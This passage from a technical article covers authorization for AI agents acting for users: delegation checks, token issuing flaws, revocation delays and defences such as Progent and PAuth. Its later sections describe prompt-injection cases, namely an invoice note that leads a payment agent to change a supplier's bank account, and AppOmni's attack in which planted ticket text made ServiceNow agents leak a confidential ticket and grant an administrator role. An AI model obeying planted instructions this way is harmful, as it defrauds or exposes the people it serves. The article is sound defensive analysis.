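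The engine receives the query "may this agent view this folder?" Bob may view the folder, he has delegated to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right department. All three conditions hold with Bob as *u*, so the engine allows the request and Alice gets the complaints. The theorem is still true, but the agent has let Alice use Bob's rights.

Separate sessions for Alice and Bob don't prevent the leak. In the published model, a session is linked to its agent but not to a user, and the engine turns the active sessions into a list of agents before it decides. Even if Alice's session is confined to engineering, Bob's session puts the agent on the list for support. The leak may therefore occur while Bob is using the agent and stop after he logs off.

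To prevent this, the check has to start with the user in the request instead of searching for any user who fits. For a request by agent *a*, in session *s*, on behalf of user *u*, all of these must hold:

1. *u* has permission *r* on *o*.
2. A chain of valid delegations that cover *r* leads from *u* to *a*.
3. *s* is a session of *a* for *u*, in a scope that covers *o*.

The service takes *u* from the validated token. When Alice asks for the complaints, condition 1 fails. When Bob asks, all three conditions can hold, and if they do, he gets his summary.

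Checking separately whether Alice and the agent may view an object is a partial fix. It stops Alice from reading the complaints, but if she may read a file and has never delegated to the agent, Bob's delegation could still make the agent's check pass. Alice gains no new access, but the agent acts for her without her grant. The words "that cover *r*" in condition 2 fix a smaller problem. Ibrahim and Li's basic `delegatee` link applies to every permission, so limiting a delegation to reading requires an extra condition that tests the operation.

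Auth0 had a similar problem when modelling tasks. In its example, a user, Carla, starts a task, and the permission records link the task to Carla, the agent and the tools the agent may call. Auth0 points out that its rule for calling a tool uses the link to the agent but not the link to Carla. Its sample code therefore checks separately that Carla started the task.

That check doesn't fully close the gap in the sample code, because the next check covers only whether the agent may call the tool and doesn't specify Carla's task. Suppose the same agent is also working on a task for Bob that permits Slack messages. The engine would then allow a Slack message during Carla's task because Bob's task permits it. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* avoids this by checking whether a particular task may call the tool and requiring a link between that task and the calling agent. It says an application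 that adds tasks to its permission model also needs a separate check of the user's access.

### The code that issues tokens

All of these checks depend on the token having the right scope. If the authorization server grants too broad a scope, the scope check will compare each request with that scope and pass some requests it should reject.

GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run themselves, had a flaw of this kind. *CVE-2022-23741 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how a scoped user-to-server token could gain full administrator or owner privileges. Such a token lets an app act for a person and should carry only the permissions that both have. An attacker needed an account with administrator access to install a malicious app. GitHub fixed the flaw in four supported versions after a researcher reported it through the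 company's bug bounty programme.

The CVE Program's *Incorrect authorization in GitHub Enterprise Server token generation* (2022) locates the fault in token generation, as its title indicates. The record includes a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and an April 2025 assessment that lists no exploitation. It doesn't describe the faulty code, so it's unclear whether a separate check of the user's rights ran afterwards. Either way, developers can't rely on a sound rule for combining permissions if the code that builds the token implements it incorrectly.

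The code that issues tokens therefore needs its own checks. A new token should grant only the access that the agent requested, the user or administrator approved, and the operator registered for that agent. *CVE-2026-75866* (Legge, 2026) reports a Perl authorization server that stored each client's registered scopes but never checked them when issuing tokens.

If one token produces another, the new token must also stay within the old one's limits. AgentCap requires the new token to cover the same action and resource, allow no more calls, expire no later, and let agents pass it on fewer times. A rule like this would have stopped Capgo's limited keys from creating unlimited ones.

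A live rights check can limit the damage from some mistakes in issuing tokens, since even a token that permits everything won't let the agent exceed Alice's rights. But the check has to read those rights from the service's own records. If the service accepts a token field that lists Alice as an administrator, one mistake in the issuing code defeats both halves of the check.

App-only tokens aren't limited by a user's current rights. WSO2 (2026), which makes identity software, warned that applications could obtain every scope, including sensitive internal ones, through the client credentials grant when customers turned on the `authorize_all_scopes` setting. The setting is off by default.

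## Keeping up with changes in the user's rights

The double check depends on Alice's rights at the moment of the request, but the service has to rely on its records. After someone changes her rights, copies of the old permission result can remain in several places, and an agent can make many calls before the last copy is gone.

### Four delays

Suppose Alice changes teams and should lose her right to write to B. Four delays can come between that decision and the first refusal:

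- **Recording.** Somebody has to enter the change. If her manager decides on Friday and an administrator acts on Monday, no software can enforce the decision over the weekend.
- **Spreading.** The administrator may make the change in the company's directory, while the code-hosting service reads its own copy of the directory. The service uses the old copy until the update arrives.
- **Cached answers.** To save work, the service may keep the result of a lookup for a few minutes and reuse it.
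- **Copied rights.** The authorization server may write Alice's rights into the token, where they stay the same until the token expires.

The delays can add up. Suppose an administrator removes a right, but the change takes five minutes to reach the authorization server, and the agent renews its 60-minute token just before the change arrives. The new token still contains the right, so the agent can use it for almost 65 minutes after the removal.

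In a hypothetical case that isolates the effect of caches and copied rights, an agent makes 30 calls a minute, all needing the same right. It gets a 60-minute token at 10:00. At 10:07 an administrator removes the right, and the change reaches the service's records at once.

| Design | How long the old right can last | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rights copied into the token | 53 minutes | Up to 1,590 |
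| Live lookup, with answers cached for five minutes | 5 minutes | Up to 150 |
| Live lookup, no cache | Until calls already under way finish | Only those calls |

The 150 calls are a worst case, in which the service looked up the user's right just before 10:07. A person working through the same files by hand would make far fewer requests in 53 minutes, so a delay that was tolerable for an office app may be too long for an agent.

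But with the cache, the service needs only one lookup for every 150 calls if they all concern one object. It can also cache refusals for longer than approvals, because an outdated refusal only makes Alice wait for access she has just received, while an outdated approval lets the agent do something it shouldn't.

### Introspection and revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to check whether a token is still valid. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which returns an `active` field set to true or false. For an active token, the reply can also include the scope, the user and the expiry time.

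The service may cache this reply, but it may then accept a revoked token until the cached reply expires. Richer forbids keeping a reply past the token's expiry time and says highly sensitive services can turn caching off, though this increases traffic and server load.

Introspection covers the token but not Alice's access to B. If an administrator removes that access but doesn't change the token, the reply is still `active: true`. Introspection therefore helps keep S current, but the service still has to look up R.

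If only one of the two sets is current, the service can allow an action that the grant and the user's rights never covered at the same time. Suppose the agent's token, issued at 10:00, permits writing to C, but Alice has no right to. At 10:03 an administrator removes "write C" from the agent's grant. At 10:05 another administrator gives Alice the right to write to C. At 10:06 the service reads S from the token and R from its own records, finds "write C" in both, and allows the write.

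*Revocation* ends a token before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines an endpoint where a client can tell the authorization server to cancel a token. Whether this has any effect at the service depends on the token's format. If the token is only a reference, the service has to look it up with the authorization server, and this lookup shows whether it has been revoked. If the token is a self-contained JWT, the service usually checks the signature and expiry time itself, so it never detects the revocation. A draft of the standard edited by Lodderstedt also warns of a propagation delay among servers that are notified of revocations, during which some have been notified and others have not.

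Microsoft's Entra ID offers neither endpoint, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security company ERNW. Microsoft says it doesn't support introspection because an extra round trip for every call would add too much overhead. An administrator can disable an account and revoke its *refresh tokens*, the longer-lived credentials that apps exchange for new access tokens. But an ordinary access token that an app already holds keeps working until it expires, which can take up to 90 minutes.

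Two other proposals have not become standards. One was a list of revoked tokens that services would download regularly, but ERNW reports that the draft expired without adoption. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that an identity provider or security tool could send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. A company that has just disabled Alice's account could use it without knowing which agents she had authorised. The February 2026 version of that draft was due to expire on 29 August.

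### Shorter token lifetimes

A company can also limit the damage by issuing tokens that expire sooner. With five-minute tokens, the 1,590 calls in the illustrative case fall to at most 150, the same as with the five-minute cache. The agent must then renew its token twelve times an hour instead of once, and a network fault during any renewal could interrupt its work. Each renewal must also check Alice's current rights, because otherwise the new token will carry the old ones.

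Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. The company's *Continuous access evaluation* says Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

### Sending changes to the service

Microsoft chose to have Entra notify services when something important happens. This is Continuous Access Evaluation, or CAE. It works as follows:

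1. The agent gets an access token from Entra and uses it at a service such as Exchange, Microsoft's mail system.
2. An administrator disables the user's account or revokes the user's sessions.
3. Entra sends the event to the service.
4. At the next call, the service finds the event and rejects the token, even though it hasn't expired.
5. The rejection includes a *claim challenge*, which instructs the client to go back to Entra for a new token. Entra then evaluates the user's situation again.

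The client has to handle the challenge. Older clients reuse a stored token until it expires, so an agent that did the same would keep sending a token the service has already rejected.

ERNW measured how long four Microsoft services took to reject a token after various events. It sent a request every ten seconds and ran each combination of event and service three times, so the figures are only a rough guide.

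| Change | Delay stated by Microsoft | Delay measured by ERNW |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled, password reset or sessions revoked | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–40 seconds for SharePoint and Teams, often up to 5 minutes for Exchange |
| Entra detects a high risk that the account is compromised | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes |
| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | Instant | 0 seconds in every run |
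| Administrator changes a group's membership | Up to one day | Not tested |

Microsoft Graph was the least predictable of the four services. The same event took a few seconds in one run and several minutes in another.

Group membership matters most for the double check, because companies often grant rights through groups. When Alice changes teams, an administrator may remove her from the group that can write to B. The change can take up to a day to take effect, which Microsoft attributes to replication between Entra and the services. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make 43,200 calls in that time. Turning off the cache at the service wouldn't help, since each lookup would read the same outdated copy. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

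Under CAE, access tokens can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that a long lifetime makes apps more stable without weakening security, because events now end access when necessary. This is true only for changes that produce an event. ERNW points out that removing a role or group isn't on Microsoft's list of events, so it is unclear whether the change reaches a service before the token expires. Only seven of the services ERNW examined issued the longer tokens. A company can restore the 60–90 minute lifetime by setting a sign-in frequency in its access policy.

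Few services support CAE, too. Of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported it. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, showed no sign of support. Other companies have no public interface for adding CAE to their own services, so Alice's code-hosting service couldn't use it. Some of Microsoft's own apps also regularly used tokens without CAE, even with services that support it. Administrators can check the sign-in logs to see whether each sign-in involved a CAE token.

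Other vendors can use three open standards, which the OpenID Foundation approved as final specifications in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) covers how systems send security events to one another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), on which Microsoft based CAE, covers changes to a session, and RISC covers changes to an account's security. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025), vendors first tested their products against the final versions of SSF and CAEP in October 2025.

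The CAEP Interoperability Profile, which is meant to help different vendors' products work together, is not finished. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that reviewers' comments led the working group in September 2026 to plan revisions and restart the review. A company buying two products that support CAEP should therefore test them together.

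If an event never arrives, the service can't detect that it is missing and keeps accepting the token, whereas it can detect a failed lookup and refuse the request. Expiry times are therefore still useful as a fallback for events. A service that holds its own permission records should look up R there and use events for what those records don't contain, such as a disabled account.

### The "new enemy" problem

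A short delay in applying permission changes can let a user keep seeing material for a little longer than they should, but it can also reveal material they were never allowed to see. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues call this second problem the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*, their 2019 paper on the permission system behind Google Drive, YouTube and many other Google services. The system keeps copies of its records in more than 30 places around the world.

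Suppose Bob can read a planning document, and his agent opens it regularly:

1. At 14:00 Alice removes Bob from the document's access list.
2. At 14:01 she asks Carol to add a list of planned redundancies, and Carol does.
3. At 14:02 Bob's agent opens the document. The server that handles the request has a copy of the permissions from 13:59, in which Bob still has access.

The agent gets the list of redundancies, although Bob never had the right to read it. Alice did everything in the correct order, but the server combined new content with old permissions.

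Applying permission changes out of order can cause the same problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Carol then moves new files into it. The files inherit the folder's permissions, so a server that has processed Carol's change but not Alice's would let Bob open them.

Google could avoid this by always using the very latest permissions, but that would require slow communication between distant data centres for every check. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token called a *zookie*, which isn't a credential at all but an encoded timestamp:

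1. When Carol saves her change, the application asks Zanzibar whether she may make it. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie for that moment.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new content, in a single write.
3. When Bob's agent asks for the document, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar with its check.
4. Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as the zookie. Those include Alice's change at 14:00, so it refuses.

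This works because Zanzibar's database assigns timestamps that follow cause and effect. Carol's change came after Alice's, so it gets a later timestamp, even though Alice made her request to Carol outside the system.

A zookie guarantees only that the permissions Zanzibar checks are at least as recent as the content. If nobody had changed the document since 13:00, Zanzibar could still use slightly old permissions, and Bob's agent might be able to open it shortly after Alice removed him. The agent would then see only text that Bob could have read before his removal. For changes to content, Zanzibar always checks the latest permissions. A team building a double check could do the same, using the latest rights for writes and sufficiently recent ones for reads.

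Pang and colleagues also report that permission checks took longer when they needed fresher data. During a week in December 2018, 95% of checks that could use data more than ten seconds old finished within about 9 milliseconds. Checks that needed newer data often had to contact another region, and 95% of them finished within 60 milliseconds. These slower checks were about a hundred times less common, so most requests avoided the delay.

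AuthZed's open-source permission system, SpiceDB, has a mechanism similar to Google's, called ZedTokens. In both systems, the application must store the consistency token with the content and send it back. A search index or an agent's document store that keeps the text but drops the token loses this protection.

### Between the check and the action

Even an uncached lookup shows what Alice's rights were slightly before the action. If Alice loses a right at 10:07, and the service checks just before then but finishes the write just after, the agent has used a right she no longer has. The gap between the check and the action may last milliseconds for a simple call, but it grows when an action waits in a queue or when one check opens a connection that stays open for hours.

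Shared editing is an example of such a connection. Microsoft says that when several people have the same Office document open, CAE might not end a user's access until they close the document or the app. If the company has a policy on network addresses, that access lasts at most an hour by default, and an administrator can shorten the limit. An agent that never closes its documents might keep access for much longer than a person would. A service can check rights again at intervals during a long session or before saving each change.

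For queued work, Zhou and Zhang suggest recording which version of the grant authorised each operation, so that the component carrying it out later can check whether anyone has revoked that grant. This check covers only the token's granted scope. The component also has to look up the user's current rights, since the user may have lost the right even if nobody changed the agent's grant.

The service can completely close the gap between the permission check and the change only by making them one indivisible step, as described earlier. Applications that use Zanzibar don't have to do this. They must check permission when a user changes the content, but the check doesn't have to be in the same database transaction as the change, so a small gap may remain.

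### When Alice's rights grow

Rights can also expand after the grant. The agent's token still permits

S = {read A, read B, write B, write C}

Suppose Alice loses all access to repository B, later gains write access to C, and then regains her old access to B. The last column shows a stricter rule, explained below.

| Event | Alice's rights now | S ∩ R | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice authorises the agent | read A, read B, read C, write A, write B | read A, read B, write B | read A, read B, write B |
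| She loses B | read A, read C, write A | read A | read A |
| She gains write C | read A, read C, write A, write C | read A, write C | read A |
| She regains B | read A, read B, read C, write A, write B, write C | read A, read B, write B, write C | read A, read B, write B |

When Alice gains the right to write to C, her agent can immediately do so too, without new consent, because the token's scope already included "write C" and only the rights check was blocking it.

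Whether this is a fault depends on what the original consent meant. If an administrator approved the agent for a whole team, intending it to write wherever each colleague can, the result is correct. If Alice approved the agent herself, she may have done so because B was the only repository it could change. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between choices within an existing grant and changes that expand the grant, which need approval from someone authorized to give it. The administrator who gave Alice access to C had the authority to expand her rights, but may not have known that her agent would gain access too.

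The stricter rule follows from the idea that people can delegate only the authority they have. When Alice authorised the agent, she could give it no more than her rights at that time, so it received S ∩ R(at grant). She may have lost some of those rights since, so the service also has to check the current ones:

effective permission = S ∩ R(at grant) ∩ R(now)

The first two sets stay fixed, so a promotion can't add anything to the agent's permissions, but the agent still loses any right that Alice loses. The rule doesn't require fresh consent for rights that Alice loses and then regains, as the last row shows. A company that wants to require it has to remove lost rights from the stored set permanently.

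A service may already apply something close to this rule. If the authorization server issues a token for the overlap between the grant and Alice's rights, and the service then looks up her current rights, the service is checking all three sets. But at the next token exchange, the authorization server may recalculate the overlap using her new rights, which would add "write C" to the token. The company therefore has to store R(at grant) with the consent and use it each time it issues a token.

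The main drawback is that the agent can't use anything created after the grant. If Alice creates repository D next week, it won't be in R(at grant), and her agent can't read it until she consents again. A mail assistant would be useless if the stored rights listed individual messages, because it could never open a new one. The company can avoid this by storing broader rights, such as "read Alice's own mailbox" or "write to engineering repositories". The agent can then use new items in those categories, but it doesn't gain the rights Alice gets if she becomes an administrator.

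Storing the old rights also takes space, particularly if a user has access to millions of files. Storing only the date of the grant and looking up the rights as they were on that date would save space, but the permission system would have to keep a long history. Zanzibar deletes old versions of its records after a configurable period, and its protocol deliberately doesn't let applications check rights as of an arbitrary past moment.

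For ordinary reading, the plain double check is probably the better choice, since people expect an assistant to see their new files. The stricter rule makes more sense for deleting data, making payments and managing other people's accounts, because a promotion could turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one. A company could also calculate which actions the agent is about to gain,

S ∩ (R(now) − R(at grant))

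and ask Alice about those alone. Here that would be one question, about writing to C.

### What a live check can't undo

Refusing the agent's next call does not undo what it has already done. Zhou and Zhang note that the effect of revoking access depends on how far an operation has progressed.

Suppose the agent copied B to its own workspace at 10:05, two minutes before Alice lost access. The service can refuse further reads, but the agent can still answer questions from its copy. Stopping this requires controls on the copied data, which a later section covers.

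The agent may also have submitted a request that another service will carry out later, such as a payment scheduled for the evening. Revoking the agent's token doesn't cancel the payment, so somebody has to cancel it at the service that accepted it, if that service allows cancellations. And if the agent has emailed a file to a customer, changing permissions won't remove the file from the customer's mailbox.

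An agent may lose its permission before it learns whether a request succeeded. Suppose Alice's purchasing agent orders a laptop at 10:06 and gets no reply, and Alice revokes its permission at 10:07. The agent can't try again, but the supplier may have accepted the original order. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the laptop as possibly bought until the supplier confirms whether it was. A person may have to ask the supplier, since the agent no longer has access.

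When a company removes a user's right because it suspects misuse, someone also needs to review the agent's recent actions and deal with each copy, pending request and sent message separately.

### Forgotten grants and stolen tokens

A live check eventually stops the agents of people who have left the company. It doesn't stop an agent that Alice tried once and forgot about if she still works there, because the grant and her rights are both still valid.

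The available figures suggest this is common, but they come from companies that sell security products. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an interview with the chief executive of the vendor Token Security, cites the company's research. It found that 65.4% of the chatbots that could take actions had never been used since their creation but still had working credentials. It also found that 51% of the chatbots' actions on outside systems used hard-coded credentials, such as a fixed key in the configuration, instead of OAuth. Such a key may not identify a user, and then the service has no user rights to check.

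Material Security, which sells a product that monitors OAuth grants and revokes risky ones, surveyed security leaders and reported the results in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. Of those surveyed, 80% considered unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor grants at scale, and 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

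A company can reduce the number of forgotten grants by revoking any that go unused for a set period and asking the user to approve the agent again if it is still needed. Unused grants are a risk partly because each may leave behind a token that somebody can steal.

In 2025, an attacker stole tokens for Drift, a sales tool from Salesloft that connected to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep records about their own customers. According to The Hacker News, the attacker used valid refresh tokens for these connections to enter the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations. The attacker exported data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other services. Two-step login did not prevent this, because the customers had already approved the connections and the attacker could use the tokens without logging in.

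A double check alone would not have stopped this. The tokens still carried the scope that the customers had approved, and as long as the accounts behind them kept their rights, every request within both limits would pass. Checking those rights more often would not have helped, because they had not changed. Short-lived access tokens would have helped little, because the attacker could use a refresh token to get new ones.

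The check does limit a thief to S ∩ R, so a narrow grant reduces the loss. To stop the thief altogether, the customer or the vendor has to notice the theft and revoke the tokens, or the service has to require more than the token. For example, Richer mentions the *proof-of-possession* token, which works only with a request the client has signed using a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

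## Harmful actions that pass both checks

The double check establishes that the user could perform an action, not that the user asked for it. An agent can therefore do harm without ever leaving S ∩ R. Suppose Erin, who pays suppliers for Alice's company, has an agent that processes invoices. Its permitted actions can go wrong in four ways:

- Erin asks it to remove duplicate suppliers, and it misreads the request and deletes two separate companies with similar names.
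- Someone hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent follows it.
- The agent adds a supplier and then pays an invoice. Both steps are routine, but together they can send money to a company that doesn't exist.
- Erin used to work in payroll and can still edit staff bank accounts because nobody removed the right, so her agent can edit them too if its grant is broad enough.

### An invoice with new bank details

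Erin's agent has a token that permits it to read invoices, edit supplier records and pay suppliers. Erin has the right to do all three herself. The agent needs the editing permission because suppliers move offices and change their contact details.

She asks the agent to pay invoice 4417 from Northgate, a paper supplier. A fraudster has altered the invoice, adding a note at the bottom that Northgate has changed banks and that its record needs updating before payment. The agent follows the note.

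| Step | In S? | In R? | Did Erin ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 4417 | yes | yes | yes |
| Replace the bank account in Northgate's record | yes | yes | no |
| Pay invoice 4417 | yes | yes | yes, but not to this account |

Each of these steps passes both checks. The token is valid, the permission records are current, and Erin could have typed in the new account number herself. A limit on the amount wouldn't help, because the amount is correct. A rule that payments must go to the account on record wouldn't help either, because the agent has just changed the record.

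The service would receive the same calls if Northgate really had changed banks and Erin had asked the agent to enter the new number, and nothing in S or R distinguishes the two situations.

### Text planted by another user

In November 2025 AppOmni reported a working attack of this kind on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agent system. (It is separate from the ServiceNow impersonation flaw described earlier.) Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a test user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user put instructions in a ticket's description. An administrator then triggered an agent that read the ticket.

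The agent followed the planted text and recruited a second agent with more powerful tools. The two agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the test user's own ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, an agent followed planted text and gave a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

According to AppOmni, Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, not those of the user who wrote the text. This is the approach recommended earlier. In this case, the user who started the interaction was an administrator, who could read the confidential ticket and edit the other one. A live check of the administrator's rights would allow both operations, and checking more often would not change the result because nobody's rights had changed.

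According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello largely agreed, calling the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents published to the same channel join one team and can find each other. ServiceNow's reply is a fair description of the access control, but customers still have to find another way to stop actions that nobody requested.

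The service could require an action to be within the rights of both the administrator and the person who wrote the ticket. That would have stopped the copying, because the test user who planted the ticket couldn't read the confidential one.

This rule would also stop most useful work. Northgate has no rights in Erin's finance system, so an agent limited by Northgate's rights couldn't pay any of its invoices. An agent that read twenty documents could do only what all twenty authors were allowed to do. The rule also fails if the person who planted the instruction has extensive rights, as when an attacker takes over the finance director's mailbox and sends the instruction from there.

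A better approach starts from Zhou and Zhang's distinction between choices within a grant and changes that expand it. An agent can use text it reads to make those choices, but that text can't authorise it to expand the grant. In their example, the agent can use a trusted directory to look up the address of the recipient the user named, but copying in somebody else because of an instruction in a retrieved document would be a new disclosure.

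Erin's agent can take the amount and the reference number from the invoice, but it must take the bank account from the supplier record. Only an employee who has confirmed the change with Northgate may change that record. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that enforces rules like these about where the sensitive values in a tool call may come from. The planter's rights do matter when the agent writes its results somewhere the planter can read. The next section covers where data may go.

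### Permitted steps that do harm together

Many companies don't let one person both add suppliers and pay them, because that person could invent a supplier and pay it. If a company gives Erin both rights, it relies on her honesty, and her agent can add a supplier and pay it within seconds. Microsoft points out that agents chain actions across systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step".

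*Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with this by adding prohibited combinations to the scope. A scope there has four parts: the permitted resources P, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a list X of pairs of action types that must not occur together. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is

(P₁ ∩ P₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate along the chain, so an agent further down can't remove a prohibition. In Erin's case, X would include the pair "edit bank details" and "pay supplier". Once the agent had changed Northgate's bank details, it could no longer pay anyone in that session.

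Someone has to think of each harmful pair in advance, and 20 types of action make 190 pairs. *Bounded Agents* also acknowledges that coarse types weaken the check. If the company classes both editing and paying as "write finance data", for example, there is no pair to prohibit. An agent might also change the account on Monday and pay on Tuesday, in a new session with no record of the change. The finance system could guard against this by holding payments to any recently changed account until an employee confirms the change, whichever agent or person made it.

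The two steps may also belong to different agents, one that maintains supplier records and one that makes payments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing the permissions of all a company's agents before they run, to find harmful combinations across departments. The company can then add an approval step between those agents or remove a permission from one of them.

Leftover rights need a different remedy. The service's records correctly show that Erin can edit staff bank accounts, so the rights check passes, even though the company would remove the right if anyone noticed it. Erin may have forgotten she has it, but an agent trying to finish a job could try it. Regular access reviews reduce R for both Erin and the agent. Until a review removes the old right, a narrow token stops the agent from using it.

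The size of R also determined how much damage Costello's planted text could do. If a support worker without access to the confidential ticket had started the same agent, the agent couldn't have copied it. People with administrator accounts can therefore limit such damage by using an ordinary account when they ask agents to process text from outsiders.

### Adding the task as a third condition

To refuse the change to Northgate's account, the enforcement point needs to know what Erin asked for. If T is the set of operations her task calls for, the rule becomes

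effective permission = S ∩ R ∩ T

The difficulty is that T starts out as a natural-language prompt. South and colleagues say such prompts alone are an incomplete way to set permissions, because users can give the wrong instructions, attackers can inject their own, and prompts are hard to audit. They want to convert prompts into structured rules that a machine can check.

For "pay invoice 4417", the company could approximate T in three ways.

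| Control | Limit for this task | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A grant for one task | The token permits reading invoice 4417, reading Northgate's record and making a payment, and expires in an hour | The agent pays a different account, if the payment tool accepts any account number |
| A rule on call arguments | The agent may pay only the account in Northgate's record, and only the amount on the invoice | The agent pays the same invoice twice |
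| Approval of an exact operation | Erin approves one payment of $3,180 to the account ending 4821 | Erin approves a payment that she should have refused |

All three would block the change to the bank account, since none of them includes editing a supplier record. They differ in how closely they control the payment.

The distinction between the first two controls is easy to miss in practice. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which restrict the tools an agent can use but don't, by default, authorise each call with its arguments, so an agent with the payment tool can pay anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places to apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments, the amount of data returned, and the authority given to a sub-agent.

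Approving an exact operation works only if the agent can't get approval for one payment and then make another. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standardised description of the operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation.

### Deriving the limits from the request

Nobody is going to write a fresh policy for every invoice, so researchers have built systems that derive one from the user's request.

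Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. For Erin's request it would work like this:

1. A language model reads her request and the list of tools, then writes rules such as "allow `read_invoice` when the ID is 4417". It hasn't seen the invoice yet, so text in the invoice can't influence these rules.
2. The checker compares every tool call with the rules. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows.
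3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose an updated set of rules.
4. A solver (a program that settles logical questions) works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't.
5. If they wouldn't, the update takes effect at once. If they would, it needs approval.

Step 4 tests whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. After the agent looks up Northgate's record, the model can narrow the payment rule to the account ending 4821 without asking anyone. If the altered invoice then misleads the model into proposing a rule for editing supplier records, the solver identifies an expansion. The approver, which may be a person or an automatic setting, decides whether the expansion is a good idea.

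Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the OAuth scopes that services already have and look for the smallest set that will do. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, which is the number of methods that the scope unlocks, and chooses a set V of scopes that minimises

Σ cost(v), for all v in V

on condition that V covers every call in the plan. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give this result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, a program can call 24 of the 37 methods under more than one scope. MiniScope then asks the user for any permission the agent lacks, which the user can allow once, for the session or always. It holds the user's credentials itself and blocks calls outside the granted permissions.

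If the altered invoice led Erin's agent to add an edit to its plan, MiniScope would prompt her for a permission she wasn't expecting, and she could refuse. If she had already chosen "always allow" for that permission, MiniScope wouldn't prompt her. It also can't control which account the agent pays. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that use a permitted tool with different arguments.

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the authorization server decides whether a tool suits the user's task. A trusted proxy passes the user's original request to the server, so the agent can't reword it. When the agent asks for access to a tool, the server uses a language model to compare the request with the tool's name and description. The server leaves unsuitable tools out of the token. This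 method, too, controls only which tools the agent gets and doesn't restrict how the agent uses them.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go furthest by trying to authorise exact operations. They argue that finer scopes can't do this because there are too many possible amounts and recipients, and because some values don't exist yet when the user grants access. In their example, a user wants to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from an account at Chase.

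In their system, PAuth, each service receives the user's task, has a language model translate it into a short program, and derives from that program the call it should expect. If Citi reports a balance of $400 and the program therefore calls for a payment of $100, Chase accepts that amount and rejects $101. Citi signs the balance, so the agent can't make one up. If the agent makes a call the program doesn't include, the user is asked about it. If Erin's task were "pay invoice 4417 to the account in Northgate's record", a call to change that record would match nothing in the program, so Erin would be asked.

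### How well the systems performed

| System | Test | Security result | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | Two benchmarks of simulated tasks with injected instructions, AgentDojo and ASB | On AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, against 39.9% with no defence. On ASB, 3.9% succeeded, against 70.3% | Success on legitimate tasks stayed about the same |
| MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues | Model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack | Narrower permissions than language models chose, with no measure of attack success | 1–6% more delay and a confirmation for 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests, with no measure of task success |
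| Task-to-scope matching, by El Helou and colleagues | Model-written tasks for tools from 12 real MCP servers | 7% of the approved tools were wrong when a task needed one tool, and 19% when it needed three | It rejected 1% of the necessary tools when a task needed one, and 43% when it needed three |
| PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues | 100 tasks and 634 calls that the tasks didn't call for | It blocked all 634 | 29 of the 100 tasks, as originally worded, needed the user's approval |

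Progent has the strongest evidence, because its tests include real attack attempts and also measure how much work the agent completes. The 39.9% attack success rate is probably high for a current agent, since the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the agent used Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. Shi and colleagues also found that the first set of rules provided most of the protection, since only 2.5% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded with updates switched off. A team that wants a simpler system could write the rules once, before the agent reads anything from outside, and get most of the benefit.

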